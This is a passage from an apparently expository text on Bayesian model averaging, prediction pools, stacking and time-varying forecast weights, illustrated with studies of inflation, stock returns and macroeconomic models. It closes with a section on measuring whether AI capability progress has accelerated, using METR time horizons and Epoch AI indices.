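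Groen and colleagues repeated the exercise with only 16 models, which differed in the past inflation rates they used. For consumer spending prices, choosing matched averaging for the current quarter. A year ahead, choosing did slightly better, with an RMSE of 0.94 against 0.96 and a CRPS of 0.79 against 0.84. For GDP prices in the current quarter, the chosen model's RMSE was 2.09, against 0.96 for the average, but both had a mean absolute error of 0.98. This implies that the chosen model forecast as well as the average in most quarters and was badly wrong in a few.

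Averaging over predictors did not make up for leaving out breaks. Without breaks, the averaged year-ahead forecast had an RMSE of 1.37 for consumer spending prices and 1.63 for GDP prices, much worse than the benchmark. Every regression in that average used a fixed relation between inflation and its predictors since 1960. When the test began in 1985, after the high inflation of the 1970s and early 1980s, the average with breaks had year-ahead errors 12% and 15% below the benchmark's.

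For some point forecasts, a simple rule did as well as averaging. Forecasting GDP inflation as the mean of the last four quarters gave an RMSE of 0.91 for the current quarter, the same as averaging over half a million regressions. But the rule's CRPS, which scores the whole forecast distribution, was 1.21 against 0.97 for the average, so averaging improved the distribution more than its centre. A year ahead, the averaged distribution was 26% to 30% better than the benchmark on a score that emphasizes unusually low inflation, but 11% to 25% worse on one that emphasizes unusually high inflation.

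### Stock returns

Monthly stock returns are mostly noise, so even the best possible forecast can explain very little of them. *Bayesian Model Averaging in the Presence of Structural Breaks* (Ravazzolo, Paap and colleagues, 2006) averaged over all 2,048 combinations of 11 predictors to make 360 one-month forecasts of the return on the S&P 500 share index, from 1976 to 2005. The RMSE of the averaged forecasts was 4.58 percentage points when the coefficients could break and 4.64 when they couldn't. One regression on all 11 predictors also had an RMSE of 4.64.

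A small gain in accuracy can still matter to an investor. Ravazzolo and colleagues simulated an investor who divides her money between shares and bonds each month according to the forecast. The table shows yearly results, before trading costs, for a moderately cautious investor who does not borrow or sell short. The Sharpe ratio is the average monthly return above the risk-free rate divided by its standard deviation.

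| Strategy | Mean return | Standard deviation | Sharpe ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shares only | 11.9% | 15.0% | 0.117 |
| Half shares, half bonds | 8.9% | 7.5% | 0.117 |
| Regression on all predictors | 7.7% | 5.0% | 0.109 |
| Averaging, no breaks | 6.5% | 1.7% | 0.109 |
| Averaging with breaks | 9.7% | 8.0% | 0.138 |

This investor would pay up to 1.3% a year to switch from an all-share portfolio to the strategy based on averaging with breaks, but only 0.45% to switch from the half-and-half mix. With trading costs of 0.5%, the mix did better than the strategy. For a more cautious investor, the strategy's Sharpe ratio fell from 0.207 in the first decade to 0.158 in the second and 0.019 in the third.

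Averaging without breaks did no better than the regression on all predictors, so the improvement depended on allowing for breaks. Because Ravazzolo and colleagues did not test one selected model with breaks, their results cannot separate the value of averaging from the value of allowing for breaks.

Tsai, Wang and Zhu (2010), in *Does a Bayesian approach generate robust forecasts?*, compared averaging with selection. They forecast the American stock market's return in the next month from 12 predictors, using data from 1954 to 2005 and fitting the models to the previous three, five or eight years. One method kept the model with the lowest BIC, and another averaged all 4,096 models with BIC weights. A third, called mixing, fitted the models to the first half of that period and weighted them by how well they forecast the second half. Tsai and colleagues measured how often each method predicted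 the right direction, and how a portfolio performed if it held only shares when the forecast was positive and only Treasury bonds otherwise.

| Years of data | Right direction: BIC | Averaging | Mixing | Monthly portfolio performance: BIC | Averaging | Mixing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 57.0% | 62.0% | 62.6% | 1.0% | 0.9% | 0.8% |
| 5 | 54.8% | 62.6% | 62.4% | 0.7% | 0.9% | 0.9% |
| 8 | 53.0% | 60.5% | 61.1% | 0.8% | 0.7% | 0.7% |

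Averaging and mixing predicted the direction of returns correctly five to eight percentage points more often than BIC did. Portfolios based on their forecasts were no better, and with three or eight years of data they were slightly worse. One reason may be that the hit rate gives a 0.1% monthly return the same weight as a 10% return, while portfolio performance depends mostly on the large moves.

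The hit rates may also overstate how well averaging forecasts. American shares rise in roughly six months out of ten, so a forecaster who always predicted a rise would have scored about as well as averaging did. An average over thousands of models, including one with no predictors, stays closer to the long-run mean return, which is positive, so averaging probably predicted a rise more often than the single BIC model did. The portfolio test is also inconclusive. None of the differences was statistically significant, but a gap of 0.2 percentage points a month is about 2.4 points a year, which would matter a great deal to an investor if it were real.

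### When one structure leads

If two structures forecast μ₁ and μ₂ and the forecaster chooses the first, which has probability π, the choice adds

(1 − π)² (μ₁ − μ₂)²

to the expected squared error, compared with averaging. This assumes that the probabilities are right. The table applies the formula to the firm's monthly orders, where the straight line and the constant level forecast values 2.8 apart for next month and 11.6 apart for a year ahead.

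| Probability of the chosen structure | Added squared error, 1 month ahead | Added squared error, 12 months ahead |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 2.0 | 33.6 |
| 70% | 0.7 | 12.1 |
| 90% | 0.1 | 1.3 |
| 99% | 0.001 | 0.01 |

The noise variance is 4, so choosing a structure with a probability of 90% adds little forecast error, even a year ahead. Choosing adds a lot of error only when the probability is spread over several structures and their forecasts differ.

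Two series are cointegrated if each wanders without a fixed level but some combination of them keeps returning to one, as the prices of two similar bonds might. When modelling several series, the number of such combinations is uncertain. Peters, Kannan and colleagues (2010), in *Model Selection and Adaptive Markov chain Monte Carlo for Bayesian Cointegrated VAR*, found that in simulated series of 100 observations, the posterior probabilities were so concentrated on the correct number that averaging over models with different numbers would have brought little benefit.

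Results for real prices were less clear. For three American share indexes between 2005 and 2008, the most probable number of combinations changed as Peters and colleagues added data, and it was sometimes hard to tell whether there were one or two. They then compared choosing with averaging on two government bond series and a share index, using 100 randomly chosen stretches of 50 days and forecasting 10 days ahead. They concluded that averaging represented the uncertainty of the forecasts more accurately. The improvement was in the stated range of outcomes, which normally widens when the structures disagree. The period had fewer than 800 trading days, so many of the stretches overlapped and the test provides much less evidence than 100 separate stretches would.

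Zeng and Li (2020), in *Bayesian Median Autoregression for Robust Time Series Forecasting*, used BIC weights to average over the number of past values in an autoregression. In their simulations, BIC usually picked the true number, so averaging could add little there. They also replaced the normal noise in the candidate models with Laplace noise, which has heavier tails, so that outliers affect the fit less. They report that these models often gave better point and distribution forecasts of American macroeconomic series than the alternatives they tried that model the mean, but better candidates help whether a forecaster chooses one model or averages over several.

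### Equal weights

The simplest average gives every model the same weight. Whatever the weights wᵢ, if the individual forecasts are fᵢ and their average is f̄, then

(f̄ − y)² = Σᵢ wᵢ (fᵢ − y)² − Σᵢ wᵢ (fᵢ − f̄)²

The squared error of an average forecast is never larger than the average squared error of its members. It can be larger than the best member's, but it can also be smaller than every member's when some forecasts are too high and others too low.

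The two models' errors partly cancelled in the hold-out test on the eleven-year series, where the straight line's forecasts were too low in all three years and the kink model's were too high. An equal-weight average of the two had an RMSE of 0.4, compared with 0.8 for the line and 1.1 for the kink. If both models had been too low, the average would have fallen between their forecasts and been less accurate than the better one.

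In 2018, Spyros Makridakis and colleagues ran the M4 competition, which tested forecasting methods on 100,000 series from business, economics, demography and other fields. Of the 17 most accurate methods, 12 were combinations. One benchmark, an equal-weight average of three exponential smoothing methods, had an overall error about 1% lower than that of a standard program that selects a single smoothing model by AICc.

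Equal weights often match or beat weights estimated from past forecasts, even though estimated weights can favour the more accurate models. Stock and Watson called this the forecast combination puzzle in a 2004 study of output growth in seven countries. In 2009, Jeremy Smith and Kenneth Wallis attributed it to error in estimating the weights.

Let e₁ and e₂ be the errors of two unbiased forecasts. If the first has weight w, the combined error is

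e₂ − w(e₂ − e₁)

The w that gives the smallest squared error in past data is the coefficient from regressing e₂ on e₂ − e₁, so it has estimation error. If the errors from T past forecasts are independent and normally distributed, this estimation error raises the expected squared error of the next combined forecast by a fraction 1/(T − 2). With m forecasts, the fraction is (m − 1)/(T − m).

| Past forecasts available | Cost of estimating weights, 2 forecasts | Cost of estimating weights, 10 forecasts |
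|---|---|---|
| 20 | 5.6% | 90% |
| 40 | 2.6% | 30% |
| 100 | 1.0% | 10% |
| 200 | 0.5% | 4.7% |

Equal weights avoid estimation error, but they ignore differences in quality. Suppose the second forecast has an error variance 20% larger than the first and the two errors have a correlation of 0.8. The best weight on the first is 72%, but equal weights raise the squared error only 2.3% above the minimum. A forecaster with fewer than about 45 past forecasts (45 years of yearly data) would therefore do better with equal weights than with estimated ones, even though one model is better.

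The method that came second in the M4 competition also fits this explanation. It combined several standard methods using weights that a machine learning program had learned from a very large number of series, which allows far more precise estimates of the weights than one series does.

BMA weights come from the marginal likelihoods instead of past combination errors, but they too are estimated from a limited sample. For the eleven-year series, equal weights on all eight structures give a forecast of 21.6 for year 16, close to the 21.3 from BMA, but they raise the forecast variance from 1.52 to 2.13. The variance rises because the implausible late kinks, whose forecasts are very uncertain, each get an eighth of the weight instead of 3% or 4%. Equal weights therefore work best once the forecaster has removed the poor candidates.

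### Conditions that favoured each approach

Averaging helped most in the study of inflation with half a million regressions, where no model had more than a few percent of the probability. Choosing did about as well, and sometimes better, when the pool of models was small or one structure had nearly all the probability. Averaging also makes little difference when the structures are very similar. In the Treasury bill study, averaging over the number of past breaks left the forecast error unchanged to four decimal places.

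The number of observations per predictor was a less reliable guide to the benefit of averaging than Draper had hoped. In the stock market study, averaging beat BIC's hit rate by more with five or eight years of data than with three.

When every candidate model lacked a needed feature, averaging lost as much accuracy as choosing one model would have. Regressions without breaks forecast inflation poorly a year ahead, no matter how many of them the researchers averaged. When a forecaster doubts all the candidate models, a rolling window or an average of the last few values is an easy check on both approaches, and in several of these studies it was hard to beat.

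The studies of inflation, stock returns and the sixty macroeconomic series forecast at most about a year ahead, and most of their series were growth rates, returns or interest rates, which have no strong trend. The M4 competition's forecasts went up to six years ahead. In a trending series, the gap between a straight line and a line with a breakpoint widens with each year ahead, so the gain from averaging should be greatest over decades. Forecasters have the fewest past outcomes for checking forecasts that long, because a 60-year series contains only three separate 20-year periods.

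## When does Bayesian model averaging fail, and what can replace it?

BMA assumes that one structure on the list produced the data. José Bernardo and Adrian Smith called a problem M-closed when that is true, and M-open when the true process is not on the list and nobody can write it down. Most forecasting problems are M-open. For these problems, BMA still calculates its weights as if one candidate were true, and with enough data it puts almost all the weight on a single structure.

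### How the weights collapse

The marginal likelihood is a product of one-step forecast probabilities, so its logarithm is a sum with one term per observation. Suppose structure A's terms are on average 0.02 higher than structure B's, which means that A typically gave the outcome a probability about 2% higher. With even prior odds, the log odds in favour of A are then about 0.02 times the number of observations.

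| Observations | Odds for A | Weight on A |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 2.7 to 1 | 73% |
| 100 | 7.4 to 1 | 88% |
| 200 | 55 to 1 | 98% |
| 300 | 400 to 1 | 99.8% |
| 500 | 22,000 to 1 | 99.995% |

BMA puts more weight on structure A as the data accumulate, even though A is no better at forecasting the five-hundredth observation than the fiftieth. This is correct if A is the true structure. If both structures are wrong, a mixture of the two may forecast better than either, but BMA still moves away from that mixture.

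Yang and Zhu (2018), in *The good, the bad, and the ugly*, show this with a fair coin and two wrong models, which give heads probabilities of 0.4 and 0.6. An even mixture of the two gives heads the correct probability of 0.5, and its log score is 0.02 per toss higher than that of either model. But each toss moves the log odds between the models up or down by 0.41, so the log odds follow a random walk, with a standard deviation of about 13 after 1,000 tosses. In 73% of series that long, one of the two models, determined by chance, has a posterior probability above 99%. With 100,000 tosses, the share is 97%.

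If the first model gives heads a probability of 0.42 instead of 0.4, it is closer to the truth, and its posterior probability eventually approaches 1. But after 1,000 tosses, the worse model still has a posterior probability above 99% in about 15% of series. The best mixture would give the better model 56% of the weight, however long the series.

The collapse onto one model does no harm when the models err in the same direction. If they give heads probabilities of 0.4 and 0.42 and the true probability is higher, no mixture beats the second model. The collapse also does no harm when the model structures forecast nearly the same thing.

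Geweke and Amisano, in *Prediction with Misspecified Models*, found a serious failure of Bayesian model averaging in real data. They used three models to forecast seven American economic series, including output growth and inflation, one quarter ahead from 1966 to 2010. A dynamic stochastic general equilibrium (DSGE) model derives the economy's behaviour from assumptions about households and firms, a vector autoregression predicts each series from the past of all of them, and a factor model summarizes many series by a few common factors. The table gives average log scores per quarter, where higher is better.

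| Forecast | 1966–2010 | 1966–1984 | 1985–2007 |
|---|---|---|---|
| DSGE model | −6.19 | −7.36 | −4.76 |
| Vector autoregression | −6.29 | −8.02 | −4.48 |
| Factor model | −6.11 | −7.12 | −4.81 |
| Equal weights on all three | −5.80 | −6.85 | −4.49 |
| Best fixed weights, chosen in hindsight | −5.80 | −6.82 | −4.39 |

The factor model's log score was only 0.08 per quarter higher than the DSGE model's, but over 179 quarters that adds up to odds of 1.7 million to 1 in its favour. BMA gave the factor model nearly all the weight from the early 1970s onwards, including 1985 to 2007, when it was the worst of the three. Equal weights gave the actual outcomes a probability density about 35% higher, on average, than the factor model did.

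### How far to trust a high probability

Even a posterior model probability of 0.99 may depend heavily on the particular sample. Oelrich, Ding and colleagues (2020), in *When are Bayesian model probabilities overconfident?*, compared nine versions of a well-known DSGE model, one of which had a posterior probability of 0.99. They drew 1,000 artificial samples by resampling blocks of the original series. In 35% of the samples, one version had a probability above 0.99, but it was not always the same version, and five different ones exceeded 0.99 in at least one sample.

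They also derived how much the log Bayes factor varies from sample to sample in linear regression. If both models assume the correct noise variance σ² and the priors are wide, the variance is approximately

Var(ln B) ≈ D/σ² + u/2

Here D is the sum of squared differences between the two models' best approximations to the truth, and u is the number of parameters the models do not share. For the eleven-year series, comparing the straight-line model with the model that has a kink at year 6 gives D/σ² of about 4 and u of 1, so the log Bayes factor has a standard deviation of about 2. Its estimated value was only 1.1, or the odds of 3 to 1 for that kink. With different noise in the same eleven years, the odds could easily have been several times higher or have favoured the line.

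Draper's advice to stake out the corners of model space has a drawback. Widely different structures make D in the formula large, so a short list of them tends to produce extreme probabilities that would reverse in another sample. Oelrich and colleagues think the advice is sound only if the forecaster can also fill the space between the corners with many models. Models that assume too little noise make the problem worse. Nested models, such as a line and a kinked line, are less affected because they share most of their parameters.

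### Priors, duplicates and missing structures

BMA can also do badly when the true structure is among the candidates. In *Using stacking to average Bayesian predictive distributions*, Yao, Vehtari and colleagues (2017) simulated regressions with up to 200 observations and 15 candidate models, the largest of which was true. In the larger samples, most weighting methods found the true model, but BMA did not. They attribute this to the priors on the coefficients, which were wide enough to penalize the larger models heavily, as in the Lindley–Bartlett paradox.

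Near-duplicate candidates cause a different problem. In another of their examples, the data come from a normal distribution with mean 3.4 and standard deviation 1, and the candidates are eight normal distributions with whole-number means from 1 to 8. If 15 observations average exactly 3.4, BMA puts about 82% of the weight on the candidate with mean 3 and 18% on the one with mean 4. If the forecaster adds four more copies of the candidate with mean 4 and again gives all candidates equal prior probability, the five copies together get 53%, although neither the data nor the range of possible forecasts has changed.

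Models are rarely exact copies in practice, but the models for the seven kink dates in the eleven-year series are very similar. Giving each date the same prior probability as the line raised the kink's posterior probability from 0.59 to 0.91. Edward George has proposed dilution priors, which reduce the prior probability of models that resemble each other, but the forecaster has to decide which models count as similar.

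When candidate models are generated automatically, the list is more likely to be incomplete. In *Large Language Bayes*, a language model writes the candidate statistical models and BMA weights them. *Stacking-Based Weighting for Large Language Bayes in M-Open Settings* (2026) points out that there is no reason to expect the true model to be among them, and that BMA can then act more like selecting one model than combining several. The paper replaces the BMA weights with weights based on predictive accuracy.

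BMA also takes a lot of computation and is hard to explain. A central bank that averages half a million regressions cannot easily tell the public why its inflation forecast has risen. *Adaptive Variable Selection for Sequential Prediction in Multivariate Dynamic Models* (Lavine, Lindon and West, 2020) proposes averaging over a small set of good models for the forecast, while keeping one representative model for communication and changing it only when another would forecast better.

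### Prediction pools

A linear pool has the same form as a BMA forecast, a weighted mixture of predictive distributions, but the forecaster chooses the weights to make the mixture itself forecast well. Geweke and Amisano (2009), in *Optimal Prediction Pools*, a paper published in its final form in 2011, choose the weights that maximize

Σₜ ln [Σᵢ wᵢ p(xₜ | x₁, …, xₜ₋₁, Sᵢ)]

where the weights cannot be negative and must add up to 1. BMA multiplies each structure's densities over the whole series before comparing structures. A pool mixes the densities at each date first, so one structure can make up for another's bad forecast. Geweke and Amisano illustrate the difference with three models and two dates.

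| Model | Density on date 1 | Density on date 2 | Product | BMA weight | Pool weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.16 | 44% | 0% |
| B | 0.1 | 1.0 | 0.10 | 28% | 50% |
| C | 1.0 | 0.1 | 0.10 | 28% | 50% |

Model A has the best record, but an even mixture of B and C gives a density of 0.55 on both dates, compared with A's 0.4, so A gets no weight. A pool can therefore exclude the model with the highest individual score and still benefit from a poor model that does well where the others fail.

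To find the weights, the forecaster needs only the density that each model gave to each past outcome before it happened. The models need not be Bayesian. The sum has a single peak, so the search is quick. It took 0.22 seconds for six models of the daily return on the S&P 500 share index over 7,324 trading days.

In that study, Geweke and Amisano updated the weights each day using only past data. The pool's total log score was nearly 50 points above that of the best single model, which BMA would have favoured overwhelmingly. Over 7,324 days, this averages less than 1% more predictive density a day, so the evidence for the pool is strong but the daily gain is small. A model's weight was also a poor guide to its contribution. Removing the model with the largest weight lowered the score by 16 points, while removing the one with the smallest positive weight lowered it by 31.

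A forecaster can tune a pool of models to a score other than the log score, such as one that counts only the worst 20% of outcomes. In the simulations of *Optimal probabilistic forecasts* (2020), pools tuned to one tail gave the best forecasts of that tail when all the models were clearly wrong. When the pool was close to correct, tuning to the log score gave the best forecasts on every measure.

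Like any weighted average, a pool cannot correct an error that all its members share.

### Stacking, and why the future leaks

Stacking is an older idea from the 1990s that Yao and colleagues extended from point forecasts to whole distributions. The weights maximize

(1/n) Σᵢ ln [Σₖ wₖ p(xᵢ | x₋ᵢ, Sₖ)]

where x₋ᵢ is all the data except observation i. In the example with a true mean of 3.4, BMA converges on the candidate with mean 3, which loses about 0.08 in log score per observation compared with the truth. A mixture of roughly 60% of that candidate and 40% of the one with mean 4 loses only about 0.01. Extra copies of a candidate make no difference to stacking because they add no new mixtures. *A Bayes interpretation of stacking for M-complete and M-open settings* (2016) supplies a Bayesian justification, in which cross-validation stands in for the expected loss under the true model that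 nobody can write down.

Leaving out each observation in turn would require fitting every model n times. Yao and colleagues instead fit each model once and reweight its posterior draws to approximate the fits with one observation left out, refitting only where a diagnostic shows that the approximation is poor. They found the approximation unreliable when a model had fewer than about five observations per parameter. A kinked line with an unknown date has five parameters, including the noise variance, so by that rule stacking needs about 25 years of data rather than eleven.

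A more basic weakness of stacking in time series is that the model sees data from both sides of the missing value. *Approximate leave-future-out cross-validation for Bayesian time series models* (Bürkner, Gabry and Vehtari, 2019) explains that this overstates forecast accuracy. The size of the problem is easy to calculate for a first-order autoregression with coefficient 0.9 and noise variance 1.

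| Task | Error variance |
|---|---|
| Fill in a missing value from both neighbours | 0.55 |
| Forecast one step ahead | 1.0 |
| Forecast ten steps ahead | 4.6 |

*Leave-group-out cross-validation for latent Gaussian models* (2022) uses a similar series as an example where leaving out single values fails to measure forecasting performance. Both papers address this by leaving out more data. Bürkner and colleagues fit the model to the data before a cut-off, test its forecasts on later data, then move the cut-off forward. Doing this exactly requires many refits, so they propose an approximation that needs fewer.

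Weights learned this way come from genuine forecasts, but few of those forecasts follow a recent break. In the eleven-year series, a forecaster needs at least two readings after year 6 to estimate a new slope, so only the one-step forecasts for years 9, 10 and 11 can use it. No five-year forecast made after year 6 can be checked yet. In the example with means of 3 and 4, the estimate of the best weight has a standard error of about 0.12 after 100 forecasts and about 0.4 after ten. Ten forecasts therefore barely restrict the weight, and equal weights are a reasonable choice.

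### Weights that forget

When the best model changes over time, a fixed set of weights is wrong in every period. Dynamic model averaging, which Adrian Raftery and colleagues proposed in 2010, raises the old probabilities to a power α slightly below 1 before each update:

p(Sᵢ | x₁, …, xₜ) ∝ p(Sᵢ | x₁, …, xₜ₋₁)^α · p(xₜ | x₁, …, xₜ₋₁, Sᵢ)

Setting α to 1 gives ordinary BMA. With a smaller α, evidence from m periods ago counts αᵐ as much as today's, so the method in effect maximizes recent accuracy. It needs one-step densities and a value for α, which Lavine and colleagues report is usually between 0.95 and 1.

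Forgetting keeps the weight from collapsing onto one model. Suppose one of two models has an average advantage of 0.02 per observation in log predictive likelihood. With a forgetting factor α, its average log odds settle at 0.02/(1 − α). If α is 0.98, this is 1, which corresponds to a weight of about 73%, however long the series.

It also lets a new leader take over sooner. In Geweke and Amisano's data, the vector autoregression lost to the factor model by 0.90 per quarter up to 1984 and then beat it by 0.33 per quarter. If those margins had been constant and the two models had started level in 1966, the vector autoregression would have overtaken the factor model this long after the change:

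| α | Time to overtake |
|---|---|
| 1 (ordinary BMA) | 51 years |
| 0.98 | 14 years |
| 0.95 | 6 years |

Six years is still slow, and a smaller α makes the weights depend more on chance. If the difference between two equally good models' log scores has a standard deviation of 1 per quarter, the log odds at α = 0.95 have a standard deviation of about 3, which is enough to move a weight from 5% to 95% by chance.

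Other methods estimate how the weights move. Hoogerheide, Kleijn and colleagues (2009), in *Forecast Accuracy and Economic Gains from Bayesian Model Averaging*, regress the outcome on the models' forecasts and let the coefficients follow a random walk:

xₜ = wₜ,₀ + Σᵢ wₜ,ᵢ fₜ,ᵢ + uₜ

The weights need not be positive or add up to 1, and the constant wₜ,₀ can absorb an error that all the forecasts share. The estimation balances tracking the outcomes closely against keeping changes in the weights smooth. For monthly S&P 500 returns with four models, the schemes whose weights change over time gave a simulated investor the largest gains, even after trading costs.

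*Dynamic Prediction Pools* (Del Negro, Hasegawa and Schorfheide, 2014) combined two DSGE models, one with financial frictions (such as limits on borrowing) and one without. Its time-varying weights gave better real-time forecasts than BMA, fixed pools and equal weights. Weights can also depend on observed conditions. *Bayesian forecast combination using time-varying features* (Li, Kang and Li, 2021) bases them on recent features of the series, and *Local Prediction Pools* (2021) bases them on how well each model performed under similar conditions in the past. All these methods need past examples of the relevant conditions, so they help little when a new kind of break first occurs.

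### Weights for the horizon that matters

West (2019), in *Bayesian Forecasting of Multivariate Time Series*, stresses that AIC, BIC and the marginal likelihood all score forecasts one step ahead. A model can do well on that test and forecast poorly two years ahead. Lavine and colleagues therefore replace the one-step densities with densities for the horizon k that the forecaster cares about. Each structure's score at time t is

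s(S) = Σₕ αᵗ⁻ᵏ⁻ʰ ln p(xₕ₊ₖ | x₁, …, xₕ, S)

where h runs over past forecast dates, and the weight is proportional to the prior probability times exp[τ s(S)]. The number τ sets how strongly past accuracy affects the weights. With k and τ both equal to 1, the method becomes dynamic model averaging.

They tested it on monthly American inflation, consumption and ten-year interest rates from 1996 to 2016, with k set to 24 months and α to 0.98. At 24 months, its forecasts were better than those from averaging with one-step scores and the same α, but at short horizons they were worse. For inflation, it favoured models that used values from about a year earlier, while one-step scoring favoured models that used the previous month's value.

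Scoring long-horizon forecasts requires a long series, because the forecasts overlap and so carry little independent information. Eleven years of data are too few to score a 20-year forecast. Lavine and colleagues also score the whole forecast path from one to 24 months ahead, which improved the longer forecasts and kept one-month-ahead accuracy close to that from one-step scoring.

### One larger model

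Instead of weighting separate structures, the forecaster can build one model that contains them all and estimate where in it the data lie. Draper called this continuous model expansion. For example, the model

Xₜ = a + bt + uₜ, with uₜ = φuₜ₋₁ + εₜ

is a straight line with independent noise if φ is 0 and a random walk with drift if φ is 1. A forecaster who estimates φ can also find that the truth lies in between, which averaging over the two extremes cannot represent.

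In 1995 Raftery recommended BIC to social scientists both for choosing a model when samples are so large that significance tests reject every simple one and for averaging over models when data are scarce. Andrew Gelman and Donald Rubin agreed that the standard tests fail in those cases, but replied that nobody can select a model adequate for a purpose without considering that purpose, and that Raftery used the same narrow tool for averaging as for selection. Gelman has since said he prefers continuous model expansion to averaging over separate models. Where expansion is impractical, he would choose model weights by the estimated fit of the predictive distribution, as stacking does.

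A larger model handles vague priors better than averaging does. Suppose the kink in the eleven-year series can only be at year 6, and the change in slope has a normal prior centred on zero. Averaging compares a slope change of exactly zero with an unrestricted one, while the larger model estimates the change and pulls the estimate towards zero. The table gives the forecasts for year 16.

| Prior standard deviation of the slope change | Averaging the line and the kink | One larger model |
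|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 21.6 | 21.9 |
| 6 | 20.9 | 22.0 |

Making the prior ten times as wide moves the averaged forecast about halfway back to the line's forecast of 20.5. The larger model's own forecast hardly changes, because its prior only affects how far the estimate shrinks. This stability helps if the slope really changed. If it didn't, a wide prior does nothing to stop the larger model from extrapolating noise, so the forecaster needs a fairly tight prior, especially if a break could occur at any date.

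Another way to expand is a mixture model, in which each observation comes from structure i with probability wᵢ, and the forecaster estimates the weights and all the parameters together. Geweke and Amisano prove that, in large samples, the best mixture model scores at least as well as the best pool of the same structures. In one example, each value has a mean of 1 if the previous value was positive and −1 if it was negative. Both candidate models assume independent values, one with a positive mean and the other with a negative mean. The average log score is −1.97 for either model, −1.87 for the pool, −1.76 for the mixture model and −1.42 for the true process. The mixture model improves on the pool because its parameters can adjust to each other, but it still does not capture the dependence between neighbouring values.

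Yao and colleagues found that, with 4 to 50 observations, a mixture model of only three simple regressions forecast worse than stacking and took about 30 times as long to run.

Wood, Zohren and Roberts (2026), in *DeRegiME*, apply the idea to breaks. They train one neural network that weights several possible regimes for each forecast, rather than comparing different numbers of breaks, because marginal likelihoods have no exact formula for their kind of model. The weights can change suddenly or gradually, and can differ between near and distant horizons. The regimes describe the size and shape of the noise, and all share one forecast of the mean.

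On ten benchmark data sets, this improved the log score by 20% over the best alternative that used the same underlying network, but improved the squared error by only 5%. Wood and colleagues compared it with other neural forecasters, not with BMA. Eleven yearly readings would also be far too few to train such a network.

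## Has AI progress sped up, and which curve says so?

Researchers who measure artificial intelligence (AI) disagree about whether progress has sped up since 2024. Their data are short time series in which each point is one AI system's score, plotted at its release date. Several curves fit these series about equally well but give very different forecasts.

### Two measures of capability

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, measures a system's time horizon: the length of task, in human working time, that it completes half the time. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains the method. Skilled people are timed on tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and each AI system then attempts every task six times. METR fits a curve to the system's chance of success,

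p = 1 / (1 + exp[−β(ln h − ln t)])

where t is the time a person needs and h is the horizon. The horizon measures difficulty, and AI systems usually finish the tasks they can do several times faster than people. It also doesn't mean that the system has an even chance on each task. GPT-5, whose horizon was about two and a quarter hours, always completed about a third of the tasks of roughly that length, always failed another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

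Long horizons are hard to measure. In METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026), 31 of the 228 tasks take people eight hours or more, and METR had timed people on only five of those. For Claude Opus 4.5, which Anthropic released in November 2025, METR estimated a horizon of 320 minutes, with a confidence interval from 170 to 729 minutes.

The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), from the research group Epoch AI, combines results from many standard tests, or benchmarks, into one score. Claude 3.5 Sonnet (June 2024) scores about 130 and GPT-5 (August 2025) about 150.

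### Epoch AI's test of eight curves

Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (16 April 2026) compared eight curves on four series. The first two were the ECI and the logarithm of METR's horizon. The third was a mathematics index that Epoch AI built from several benchmarks. It gives each system an ability θ and each question a difficulty b and a discrimination a, and the chance of a correct answer rises with a(θ − b). The fourth was a similar index from WeirdML, a benchmark that gives a system five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools.

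| Curve | Formula | Rate of progress |
|---|---|---|
| Single line | a + bt | Constant |
| Reasoning split | One line for reasoning systems, one for the others | Constant within each group |
| Piecewise line | One line, or two with a breakpoint, whichever BIC prefers | Can change once |
| Log-augmented line | a + t(b + c ln t) | Rises slowly |
| Quadratic | a + bt + ct² | Rises steadily |
| Power law | a + b(t + t₀)ᵖ, with p above 1 | Rises |
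| Exponential | a + b exp(ct) | Rises in proportion to itself |
| Hyperbola | a + b/(t₀ − t) | Becomes infinite at t₀ |

Reasoning systems are trained to work through a problem in writing before they answer. OpenAI released the first, o1-preview, in September 2024. The METR series is the logarithm of the horizon, so a single straight line through it means that the horizon grows exponentially.

Epoch AI compared the curves using the time-ordered validation described earlier, adding one observation at a time. It used BIC to choose again between one line and two at each step, so the validation also tested the selection step. The main score was the forecast error over the next six months.

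Fitting reasoning and non-reasoning systems separately gave the best forecasts on the ECI, the METR horizon and the mathematics index. Reasoning systems started at a higher level and then improved two to three times as fast as the others. On WeirdML, a single line forecast best. WeirdML allows few attempts and no tools, and Epoch AI suggests that recent training has not focused on working under those limits. Epoch AI also notes that the series has only about a year of data from before reasoning systems, too little to detect a break reliably.

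Other curves with rising rates came close to the overall winner. Epoch AI repeated the comparison, leaving out one observation or one block of 10% of the days each time, and for each series kept as plausible every curve that beat the winner in at least 5% of these trials. It did not settle on a growth rate. The conclusions held under four ways of preparing the data, such as using only record-setting systems or only the main releases of three large companies.

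The test has less evidence behind it than the number of forecasts suggests. For the ECI, the first forecasts start in June 2024, which leaves fewer than four separate six-month periods before April 2026. The reasoning split also benefits from hindsight, since nobody in early 2024 would have listed it as a candidate. The three series that sped up mostly cover programming and mathematics, where companies can train models easily because computers can check the answers. Progress elsewhere may not have sped up as much.

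### Breakpoints chosen by AIC and BIC

Epoch AI earlier fitted one breakpoint to each series, using data up to late 2025. In these fits, the ECI's growth rate rose by 90% in April 2024 and the METR horizon's by 40% in October 2024.

Amateur analysts on an internet forum got a different date for the break in the METR series, using only the roughly fifteen record-setting systems. One found that two lines had a better AIC than a single line or a quadratic, with the break in March 2024 for the usual horizon and April 2024 for the horizon at 80% reliability. Another used BIC and repeated the fit thousands of times, each time leaving out a random fifth of the systems. The median break was in late April 2024, but the middle 90% of dates ran from January 2023 to May 2024. Leaving out points shows how much the date depends on individual systems, though it cannot replace new data. AIC and BIC both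 penalize a searched date too lightly unless the analyst adds the heavier penalty discussed earlier.

The date of the break affects which causes are plausible. A break in October 2024 fits the arrival of reasoning systems. A break in April comes five months before o1-preview, and one of the forum analysts noted that several systems without built-in reasoning were already on the faster trend line.

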